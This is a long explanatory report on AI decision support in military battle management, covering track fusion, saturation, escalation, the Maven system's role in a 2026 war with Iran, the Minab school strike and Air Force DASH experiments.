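# AI in battle management and the risk of confusion and escalation in fast, saturated battles

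## What is AI battle management, and what makes a battle fast and saturated?

Battle management means directing forces during a fight by tracking what is happening, deciding what to engage, and assigning units and weapons to do it. For most of the last century, staffs did this with radios, maps and grease pencils. In AI battle management, software does part of the work by merging reports from many sensors, suggesting what each detected object is, ranking the dangers, and recommending targets or actions. Most of these programs are decision-support systems, meaning that a person may accept or reject their recommendations. The US military's Maven Smart System is the best-known current example.

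The US military has automated parts of this work since the late 1950s, when the Air Force's SAGE computers began combining radar reports to steer interceptors towards any attacking Soviet bombers. According to NAVSEA, the US Navy's ship-systems command, the navy first deployed its automated Aegis air-defence system in 1983, on the cruiser USS Ticonderoga. *Strategic Computing* (1983), a plan from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, went further. It described a machine that would infer the enemy's intent and generate courses of action for the commander of a carrier group, which are possible plans stating who does what, with which means and when. The machine would then simulate these plans and explain how it ranked them.

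### One object, from detection to assessment

The chain is easiest to follow on a warship, where every step happens aboard one vessel. *Detect to Engage Sequence for Fire Control*, a US Navy training text, puts the reader in the role of the officer on watch in a cruiser's operations room, about 300 nautical miles off a hostile coast. An alarm sounds because the ship's receivers have picked up a radar emission. Software has compared the emission with a stored library of known radars and drawn a line on a screen showing its direction, but not its distance. The officer tells the captain. Moments later, the ship's own long-range radar picks up a faint return, which gives the distance.

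Joining those two clues is called fusion. It produces a track, the record a combat system keeps of one detected object, with its position, course and presumed identity. Bath (2020), in *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems*, says each track should correspond to one physical object and lists reasons why it may not. Objects fly close together, sensors have different errors, and data from other ships arrive late or with gaps. Heavy smoothing of the measurements gives a steady prediction of where the object will be in a minute, but lags badly if the object turns. Software does nearly all of this work, since no person could do the arithmetic in time. Operators watch for its failures, such as one aircraft that appears twice.

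The next step is identification. Equipment for identification friend or foe (IFF) queries an aircraft electronically and marks it as friendly if it returns the right code. A missing reply doesn't prove that the aircraft is hostile, because an airliner or a friendly jet with a broken transponder may not return the code either. The software therefore uses stored rules, which the navy calls doctrine, to identify the aircraft from its speed, height, route and emissions. Bath noted in 2020 that combat systems did little to combine intelligence warnings and general context numerically with the ship's own sensor data. That work is left largely to the officer, who may know that an attack is likely tonight or that a friendly patrol is due back.

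The software then ranks the tracked object against the others, typically by how soon it could strike, what it could strike and how much harm it could do. People set these priorities beforehand and can overrule them. The software matches a weapon to the threat by checking which missiles, guns or jammers could stop it, how many are left, and whether an interceptor can still reach it in time. Most weapons need a more precise track than surveillance provides, so the radar must devote more of its capacity to this object and less to the rest.

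The officer decides whether to approve the shot by checking whether the rules of engagement (standing orders on when to use force) permit it and whether the picture on the screen makes sense. After launch, the software sends many types of missile course corrections until the missile's own seeker finds the target. In the last step, assessment, the software reports whether the track has vanished or broken up, and the crew decides whether to shoot again. A confident judgment that the target was destroyed saves ammunition for the next attacker, but lets this one through if the judgment is wrong.

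Attacks on ground targets follow a similar but usually slower process called the targeting cycle: finding a target, identifying it, approving it, striking it and checking the result. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems* describes how software might support this cycle. An analyst receives a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm, picks one and asks for ways to strike it. The analyst then learns that the target is about to move and asks for new options using only aircraft already overhead. The system offers one with a bigger bomb and a revised estimate of harm. Officers still decide whether to accept the larger blast or risk losing the target, but the software has already determined which targets they looked at, in what order, and which options they compared.

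### Advice and autonomous weapons

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), such weapons are already used against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish these weapons from decision-support systems by how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank attacks it unless something stops the weapon, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

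The US Patriot air-defence system shows how this distinction blurs in practice. Blanchard and Bruun point out that Patriot has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system does. An operator in manual mode might have eight seconds to accept a recommended shot, too little time to re-examine the radar returns or telephone the next battery. The operator can look at a symbol, a speed and a heading, all supplied by the software, and decide whether to press the button. The manual setting makes Patriot a decision-support system, but the operator adds only whatever information they happen to have that the software lacks. The human contribution therefore depends less on the label than on how much time and independent information the person has, and on whether automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, leaves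 them inclined to use them.

### Three kinds of software under one name

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that people debating military AI lump together programs with little in common, and so apply a fair criticism of one program to others it doesn't fit. Three kinds of program matter for battle management.

The oldest kind consists of fixed rules and optimisation. Engineers either write the rules, such as how to classify a fast object that answers no query, or state a problem for the computer to solve. A classic problem is assigning weapons to incoming threats. The computer calculates the expected damage from each threat by multiplying the damage it would do by the chance that it survives every weapon sent against it. It then looks for the assignment that minimises the total with the missiles available. *A Novel Two-Stage Dynamic Decision Support based Optimal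 Threat Evaluation* (2009) describes a typical system, which uses libraries of threats and weapons to give each pairing a kill probability and a lethality score, then distributes the weapons with a matching algorithm. Programs like this are quick, and engineers can inspect them line by line, but they fail when the enemy does something the rules don't cover. DARPA described a radar in a then recent war that was supposed to follow manoeuvring aircraft. The other side, which owned the same radar, sent aircraft in groups of four that split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost all four, and programmers at home needed several days to fix it.

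In machine-learned recognition, developers train a model on many examples, instead of writing rules, until it can sort new images, sounds or radar signals into categories such as tanks and trucks. This works on data too messy for hand-written rules, but the model's performance depends on the examples used to train it. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model trained to spot flooded buildings in aerial pictures of Houston, which may do badly over Germany or Russia because the landscape looks different. Operators can't always tell when a model is failing.

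Language models are the newest AI tools in battle management. Vendors offer them for summarising intelligence, writing briefings and drafting courses of action. Their wide range of uses makes them attractive but also hard to test. A program that only calculates intercept points needs testing on just that task. Probasco and colleagues worry about products that answer questions, analyse intelligence, propose plans and send commands to drones through one chat window, because users will push them into tasks that nobody has tested.

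Actual products often combine all three kinds of software. A language model may write a fluent paragraph about a vehicle that a recognition model has misidentified, and the text will contain no sign of the mistake. A good result for one kind of software is also weak evidence that another kind will perform well.

### Speed, saturation and destructiveness

For a defender, speed is best measured as the time from detection to the last decision that can still change the outcome, which is shorter than the time to impact. As an illustration with round figures, suppose a ship detects a low-flying missile at 28 kilometres and must intercept it no closer than 4. At 300 metres per second, the missile covers the 24 kilometres between in 80 seconds. If the system needs 15 seconds to build a good track and the interceptor needs 10 to launch and arrive, 55 seconds remain for everything else, including human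 judgement. A missile three times as fast covers the distance in about 27 seconds, leaving fewer than 2. Tripling the missile's speed cuts the remaining time by far more than two thirds because the radar and the interceptor take as long as before.

Saturation is a state in which threats or data arrive faster than the defender can assess or engage them. Bath offers a simple formula for what numbers do to a defence. If each of L layers of defence destroys an attacker with probability p, the chance of destroying all N attackers is

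[1 − (1 − p)^L]^N

With three layers and p at 0.7, a defender has an 87 percent chance of stopping all five attackers in a group. Against twenty, the chance falls to 58 percent, even though the equipment performs just as well. The formula also overstates the defender's chances, because it assumes that the layers fail independently and that every attacker meets all three. In a saturated battle, some attackers will not meet all three because a launcher is empty, the radar is busy or an operator is still looking at the previous track. If each of the twenty meets only two layers, the chance of stopping them all is 15 percent. Cheap decoys carry no warhead but add to the load, because a person or a machine has to examine them too.

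Destructiveness is the harm a wrong or late decision can do. A late decision may lose the ship, while a wrong one may kill the passengers of an airliner or the crew of a friendly jet, or, in the extreme case, lead to the use of nuclear weapons. The greater the possible harm, the more certainty a commander will want before acting.

Speed, volume and high stakes are each manageable alone. A crew can rehearse for a single fast missile and give it their full attention. A flood of satellite pictures with no deadline can wait for more analysts. A mistake in a planned strike on a bunker beside a hospital would be terrible, but lawyers and intelligence officers can spend days checking the plan. When the three are combined, each removes the remedy for another. High stakes call for checking, but speed leaves no time for it. Delegating the routine cases would free some time, but in a mixed swarm of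 missiles, decoys and returning friendly aircraft, nobody yet knows which cases are routine. Firing early at everything avoids being late, but it hits more wrong targets and leaves launchers empty when the next wave comes.

### Levels of decision and kinds of escalation

Not every decision in a war is this hurried. Militaries distinguish three levels of decision. Tactical decisions concern the fight at hand, such as which track to shoot at. Operational decisions arrange many such fights across a region. Strategic decisions, which ultimately rest with national leaders, determine what the war is for and how far to take it. Tactical air defence runs on seconds and minutes, while the standard US cycle for planning a day's air missions takes 72 hours (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*).

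The advice software gives also varies with the level of command. In examples from Probasco and colleagues, a tactical air defender gets a list of possible airborne threats and the units able to intercept them, while a commander responsible for a whole region gets a note on unusual enemy behaviour with suggestions for deterring it. The list rests largely on physics, but the note is a guess about people, and Probasco and colleagues report that few models of combat beyond the purely physical have ever been adequately validated. The software's advice is therefore better grounded at the tactical level, where there is least time to check it. The levels also overlap. The official US account sets "no finite limits or boundaries" between them, a line that Doctrine and Disorder's *Pick a Level Any Level* quotes with some scorn. A junior officer who shoots down the wrong aircraft can cause a crisis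 that reaches a president within the hour.

A conflict escalates when it grows more violent or spreads to new places or new kinds of warfare. *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan, Mueller and colleagues, 2008) divides escalation into deliberate, accidental and inadvertent. Escalation is deliberate when a government intends it, as when it bombs an enemy's capital to force the enemy to negotiate. It is accidental when nobody meant to commit the act itself. NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 was such an act, though the crisis it caused did not lead to fighting between NATO and China.

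Inadvertent escalation happens when one side's actions escalate a conflict in a way it did not intend or expect. *Assessing the Dangers* (Klare, 2023) describes how this might happen between nuclear powers. One side fires fast conventional missiles at the other's radars and command posts, hoping to win a conventional battle. The other side mistakes this for the start of a nuclear attack and launches its own nuclear weapons first. In this example, every weapon hits its intended target and every order goes through the proper channels, so more accurate targeting advice would not have prevented the escalation.

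## Why are armed forces adopting it, and what has its use in war shown?

Armed forces are adopting AI battle management largely because their sensors collect far more data than their staffs can review. Klare (2026), in *AI Goes to War*, traces the Maven Smart System to this problem. In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to search drone video for signs of insurgent hideouts, a task that would relieve the crews who had been watching it. Intercepted phone calls accumulate even faster. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, said at the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 panel *AI, Drones, and the Iran War* that Israel collected something like a million calls a day. If each call lasted two minutes, listening to one day's calls would take more than 4,000 people working eight hours each.

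The other reason for adopting AI is speed. If a mobile launcher fires its missiles and drives off ten minutes later, a staff that needs half an hour to find it, identify it and approve a strike will be too late, however careful its work, while a staff that needs five minutes can destroy the launcher before it moves. When both sides have such launchers, the slower side loses its own and misses the enemy's, so each has reason to fear being slower even if neither wants a faster war.

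The US National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created to advise on the technology, made this argument in its *Final Report* (2021). It warned that people could not defend against drone swarms or missile attacks without AI, and that US forces could lose their technical lead within a decade if they adopted it too slowly. The commission had commercial ties, as Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, chaired it and its members included senior people from Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft, but its point about missiles holds regardless of those ties. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, also described AI adoption as a race. In a speech covered in Fox Business' *Hegseth announces push to make US leader in AI*, he promised that the United States would win it by becoming an "AI-first" force.

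Supporters also argue that software could make targeting more careful, because if a program sorts the data in minutes, staff can spend the hours saved on checking. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who first ran Project Maven, told the Council on Foreign Relations panel that he used to make this argument all the time but is no longer sure of it, because the pressure to do more has become so intense. In his experience, about two weeks into any war, somebody starts asking the staff to find more targets.

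Much of the evidence for the gain in speed comes from exercises. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that twenty people in the army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, performed about as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, adds that the next goal was 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If the same twenty people divided those decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. The hundredfold saving in staff is impressive, though some of it must come from two decades of improvements in networks and screens, and nobody was jamming the exercise. The comparison measures output and doesn't show how many of the targets were right.

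Some critics think militaries have partly invented the race. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, by the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, quotes Professor Zena Assaad on a "fabricated fear of falling behind". The objection has some force for planning whose only deadline is one a government sets itself, but much less for a crew with missiles coming in.

### The systems in service and in development

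The most ambitious US plan is Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), an effort to let any service's sensors pass data to any other service's weapons. The Pentagon later renamed it Combined JADC2 (CJADC2) to include allies. The name covers many programmes, and some of the planned links would connect to nuclear command. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found in 2025 that the Pentagon still had no overall framework to guide the investment or measure progress.

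The Air Force's contribution is the Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS), which it first conceived as a successor to its ageing radar aircraft and then turned into a network. Its best-known test took place in September 2020 at White Sands in New Mexico, where a target drone simulated a cruise missile. Software pooled the sensor data and picked an army howitzer, which shot the drone down with a high-speed projectile. An air defence officer might never have considered the howitzer, because it belonged to another service and was built to shell ground targets. The result is a good reason to join the networks up, but it is weak evidence about saturated battles, because crews in a range test have intact links, a known threat and time to prepare. The Air Force has since tested the quality of software's advice more directly in its DASH experiments.

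Maven has spread much further than either. Palantir, a US data-analysis company, took over the work after Google withdrew in 2018 amid employee protests. Maven fuses more than 150 streams of data into one picture, and its recognition models attach a confidence score to each possible detection. Once staff have formally identified a target, the software recommends weapons and ranks courses of action. According to Feldstein, approving a strike took about four clicks in a public demonstration. Shanahan thinks it is fair to ask how much of Maven is AI and how much is ordinary data-matching.

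The number of Maven Smart System users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a formal programme of record by the end of the fiscal year, which would give it a settled place in the budget. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Staff no longer have to copy data between screens, but they may also lose the chance to notice when two systems disagree and ask why.

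The Pentagon's AI strategy memo of January 2026 goes beyond Maven and sets up seven "pace-setting projects" (Department of War, 2026). The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. One of the projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. An agent is a program that works through a multi-step task without a person directing each step. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announces the launch and names the Pacific, Southern and European commands as partners. The project therefore covers both campaign plans that staffs can check for days and strikes that they must approve in minutes.

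Limited computing power may slow adoption. Harper quotes Mazol as calling computing power one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges, because the department can't train models on secret data in commercial data centres. The Pentagon also wants computers in containers near the front, where they would be useful but easier for an enemy to hit.

Ukraine has its own system, Delta, which puts reports from drones, satellites and troops on a shared digital map. Kahn and colleagues list it among Ukrainian systems that also recommend actions. The United States also gave Ukraine a reduced version of Maven, which improved commanders' view of the battlefield but, according to Vision of Humanity, left out precise targeting data. Russia's counterpart is Svod, which combines drone footage, reconnaissance and battlefield reports into one picture for commanders and forward units. Project Ploughshares explains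 that Russian officers had been failing to make timely decisions in individual engagements, and that Svod is less centralised than the networks Western countries have tried to build. Forward units with their own picture can act faster, but when one of them hits the wrong target, it is harder to establish who made which decision.

Much less is public about China. The Pentagon's annual reports on Chinese forces describe a concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which a network using AI and big data would find weak points in the US military system so that Chinese forces could strike them together. China has mostly chosen to show drones, as in a January 2026 broadcast featuring one soldier operating a formation of 200. Such a display is evidence that China can coordinate drones under favourable conditions, but it reveals little about how its headquarters would choose targets in a war.

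### What Maven and its users did in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 by 9 April, an average of over 300 a day. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, credited Maven with helping make this possible. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, said that processes that used to take hours and sometimes days now took seconds.

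The software mostly did staff work. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) describes AI tools that synthesised intelligence and helped to prioritise targets and build strike packages, the combinations of aircraft and weapons that attack together. Target lists that had taken staffs hours in earlier wars took minutes. People still decided whether to strike. Shanahan explained that a three-star commander usually approves the targets that the staff nominates, while the most sensitive may go to the defence secretary or the White House.

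The software has more influence over that decision when the target is dynamic, meaning that it appears during the fighting, such as a commander leaving a bunker. This is because the software may have found the target as well as ranked it, and the whole process may last only a few minutes. Staffs pick deliberate targets, such as a naval base, before the fighting and can study them for months. The opening strikes on Iran relied heavily on targets already on file, so the staff had the chance to check them long before the war.

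Feldstein estimated that a thousand strikes in a day leave about 70 seconds for each decision, though dividing 24 hours by 1,000 gives 86 seconds. Neither figure measures how long people spent reviewing each target, because several teams worked in parallel and approved many targets before the war began. Some targets may have had hours of attention and others almost none. For the same reason, the total of 13,000 doesn't show whether people approved the list without properly reviewing it.

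The error rate is the more important missing number. Feldstein said he did not know it for Iran, and that the Pentagon had either classified it or never calculated it. Shanahan wanted any review to compare people alone, machines alone and the two together, because people make plenty of targeting mistakes without machines. He also questioned taking pride in the number of targets hit, since hitting ten could be enough if they were the right ones.

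Evidence from earlier campaigns is suggestive at best. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, studied the use of Maven's recognition software in Somalia from December 2017. It found that civilian harm rose and found no sign that AI had reduced it. But the rise can't be attributed to the software, because the military keeps secret which strikes used Maven and the US government had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia that year.

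One of Shabibi's cases comes from the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, who lost an arm, said that the three men inside were farm labourers driving home. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was in judging what it was doing there.

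The other common comparison is with Gaza. Users of Lavender, an Israeli program that proposed suspected militants as targets, told reporters that they spent about 20 seconds reviewing each one. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had agreed to accept. If so, reviewers who took longer but applied the same standard would have approved many of the same strikes.

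Maven also included Claude, a language model from the US company Anthropic, which turned intelligence reports into plain language for officers. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, arguing that such models were not reliable enough to run weapons alone. Pentagon officials replied that they did not intend to use AI for domestic surveillance and that people would always oversee uncrewed weapons, but that no company could limit how the military used AI. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered a phase-out of its tools within six months. The dispute left the use of AI as an adviser largely untouched, but Iran objects to that use as well. According to the Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026), Iran's envoy told the UN Security Council in November that Maven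 and Claude had helped to identify targets and provide strike coordinates.

### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The fullest account of how this happened is a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which puts the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Bloomberg calls the strike the deadliest US targeting error of the century for children. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the local prosecutor's figure of 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics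 warn* (2026) puts the toll at 168 or more, and Vision of Humanity puts it at 175.

The Pentagon opened a full investigation in March. Officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for months, but Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report back until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said the inquiry was still going on. The public information therefore comes mostly from people who spoke anonymously, and some of them may have reasons to blame one party rather than another.

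In their account, the error was years old. The school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. By about 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the compound. Commercial satellite images from 2018 show painted walls, a football pitch and play markings, and the school had a public website. A US analyst recorded changes to the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

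The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, citing the New York Times, adds that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old that didn't show the school. This is hard to reconcile with commercial images from 2018. The pictures may have been older than reported, or they may have shown the building without anyone recognising it as a school. Shanahan suspected something like the second, that newer images of the site might have looked much like the old ones.

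In late February the administration demanded an overwhelming first attack to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the staff had to finish the target list quickly. They entered the Minab site into Maven with the others, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Nobody from the teams that work to prevent civilian harm reviewed the site. Hegseth had cut those teams by roughly 90 percent across the Pentagon, leaving one person of ten at Central Command, and planners had chosen not to involve them. Such reviews had become routine but were never compulsory, and nobody knows whether one would have caught the mistake.

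Officials involved in the inquiry also said some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both statements could be true, because a program can do everything its contract requires while its users believe it does more. Kahn and colleagues call this kind of automation bias an error of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm.

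Shanahan told the Council on Foreign Relations that he doubted AI was the root cause of the mistaken strike. He admitted that he had few facts and was relying on his 36 years in the military, much of it spent in targeting. To him, it looked as if someone had failed to update a file, an error made more likely by a shortage of targeting experts. Feldstein thought that, whether a person or a machine had made the mistake, the people approving the strike had been inclined to accept the information in front of them and had no time to ask how old it was.

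Old data, software, tempo and human choice are partly compatible explanations. The school would probably never have been on the list if the database had labelled it correctly. Maven didn't create the wrong label, but it seems to have given some users the false impression that the label had been checked. More time would have helped only if somebody had used it to look beyond the database, where the school's website or Google Maps entry could have settled the question in minutes. Washington created the time shortage itself, since the school had been there for years and wasn't going to move. On the published evidence, the decisions about deadlines and staffing deserve more of the blame than the software, because they removed people who might have caught a fairly ordinary clerical error and cut the time available to find it.

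After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. This supports Shanahan's hope that AI could prevent such mistakes. But it also gives users more reason to hold the expectation that failed at Minab, so they may search less hard for errors that the new functions miss.

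UN investigators judged the strike more harshly, finding that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, that this went "beyond negligence", and that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, a White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council had accomplished nothing for human rights and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. Trump, who had earlier suggested that Iran was to blame, said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what happened.

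### The September hearing and the military's replies

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from universities, think tanks and campaign groups, and none from the Pentagon.

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, argued that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". A person may lack the time, information or authority to challenge a recommendation and still be formally responsible for the strike. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International argued that once the targeting cycle runs fast enough, it becomes hard to tell afterwards whether anyone exercised judgement. She wanted the Pentagon to state in its annual reports on civilian casualties whether AI had played a part, which the law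 doesn't currently require.

Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, was more interested in how a system fails than in how autonomous it is. Small changes in a statistical model's inputs can produce very different outputs, and investigators may be unable to reconstruct why. Feldstein warned against blaming AI for everything, since it can also verify intelligence and spot changes in imagery. He said that if commanders decide a certain level of civilian harm is acceptable, the machine works within that rule.

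The commission opened with a story from Kirkuk in Iraq. In 2004 a US squad leader, Nick Ellison, met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He caught the eye of one, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. The story is a fair illustration of what a sensor feed might miss, but it is a single case that ended well, and Ellison was close enough to see a face, unlike anyone planning a Tomahawk strike.

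Cooper has confirmed that his command uses AI in various ways and says people make the final decisions to strike. A Pentagon directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. On Minab, a senior official said only that the United States does not target civilians. Six days after the hearing, Stanley told a conference that AI helps leaders make better decisions faster, and called the result "magic on the battlefield".

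These replies mostly miss Mysyshyn's argument. She accepted that a person presses the button and asked what that person could know or change. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whereas software like Maven advises people. The Pentagon could answer her with records of how long reviews lasted and how often staff rejected a recommendation, if it keeps them. Its inspector general gave little reassurance in May, finding that the programme to reduce civilian harm had lost staff, that funding for its data system had ended, and that its senior committee no longer met.

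### A dominant attacker's war

The Iran campaign showed that a large military can use AI advice in most of its targeting cycle while sustaining hundreds of strikes a day for more than five weeks. Before 2026, the evidence for this came mainly from exercises and smaller operations.

The campaign is much weaker evidence about command in a saturated battle. The United States chose when to attack and already had a list of targets. According to Shanahan, Iran gave up the conventional fight at the outset and relied on missiles and thousands of cheap drones, most of which followed pre-set routes without AI. Iran could not reach Central Command's main headquarters in Florida. An equal opponent would jam communications links, blind satellites and attack command posts while launching its own strikes. Staff would then have to choose targets and defend themselves using the same degraded information.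 Nothing published about Maven in this war shows how it would perform under those conditions.

The defending side came closest to saturation. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* quotes an Army report that calls Iran's opening barrage the most intense sustained air attack on US forces since the Second World War. The defenders intercepted most of it, but a friendly force also shot down three American F-15Es over Kuwait. On 1 March a drone hit a command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six US soldiers. According to The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), radar never detected the drone and no alarm sounded. The soldiers had left their bunkers about 20 minutes earlier, after a loudspeaker announced the all-clear.

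The Army concluded that it had made every effort to protect the troops at Port Shuaiba. Survivors disagree, and one officer has told Congress that the post had no dedicated protection against drones. In either case, better advisory software would have made little difference there unless it had also improved detection, because a program cannot rank a threat that is not being tracked.

A stronger enemy would also target the data. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* predicts that adversaries will attack data centres and undersea cables, and plant false information in the sources that decision-support systems use. It describes a case in which an AI system combined intercepted signals with open sources and led US analysts to believe that a Chinese merchant ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The US military nearly boarded the ship.

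## How well does the advice perform in tests, and would that hold in battle?

The public record of the war with Iran includes counts of targets struck but no error rate, so the best evidence on the quality of machine advice comes from experiments. The most relevant are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each sprint, programmers from several companies and one military team spend two weeks in Las Vegas working beside crews of battle managers and writing tools for one type of decision. The Air Force compares the crews' work without the tools to the work of crews using them or of the software itself. The Air Force has divided command and control into 52 such decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, whose reporter watched part of one sprint. DefenseScoop counts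 13 of them as battle management.

### The three sprints of 2025

DASH 1, in April, tested decisions about how to respond to something that appears in the battle, such as by striking, rescuing or resupplying it. US and Canadian crews worked through one scenario unaided and then another with the new tools. *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming*, published by AFCEA, a US association for military communications, reports that average decision time fell sevenfold. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people had managed alone, produced three times as many valid solutions, and made errors at about the same rate.

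Some of that gain may have come from practice. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment*, the second scenario was similar to the first, so the crews had already practiced before they got the tools. Practice alone probably can't explain a sevenfold improvement, but the Air Force could have separated its effect from that of the tools by giving half the crews the tools in the first scenario instead.

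DASH 2, in July, moved on to choosing the best available weapon for a target that someone has already identified. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that a task might need a weapon on each of two aircraft, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link between them, and that finding all of these together is slow. Six companies and a military team wrote tools for the job and tried them in 45-minute simulations.

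Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the machines made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than human teams. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, far more than a crew could read. The tools were about as accurate as humans.

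The Air Force has given several figures for the gain in speed. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the sprints, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the same team, said that the software took about eight seconds to produce ten courses of action, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. That makes the software 120 times faster per batch of plans, or 400 times faster per plan. None of these figures clearly measures what matters to a crew under attack, which is how long it takes before a person has settled on a plan that works.

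General Claude also said that some of the machine's plans would not have worked. His example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* is a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon under cloudy skies, where its sensor might not see the target. He blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in the necessary checks. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that mistakes like this are harder to catch than absurd ones. The aircraft, range and target can all be right, and a reviewer will see the problem only by thinking about the weather.

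Henley's claim of human-level accuracy and General Claude's complaint can both be true, since human crews make bad plans too. But software may repeat the same error across many plans. A program that ignores cloud can ruin every plan made on a cloudy day, not just the one that a tired officer would ruin by forgetting about it. One company's tool produced valid recommendations about 70 percent of the time, and Ohlund estimated that a single fix to its algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent. If he was right, one flaw made roughly a fifth of the tool's recommendations invalid.

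The experiment also showed why people might struggle to check the results. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft, though a satellite might do better without putting a crew at risk. He valued software that suggested such alternatives, but said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle-management programmes, recommends keeping each tool's task narrow enough that operators have a fair idea what the answer should look like. That is sensible, but operators will be least able to judge options they would never have thought of, and suggesting those options is a large part of the reason for having the tool.

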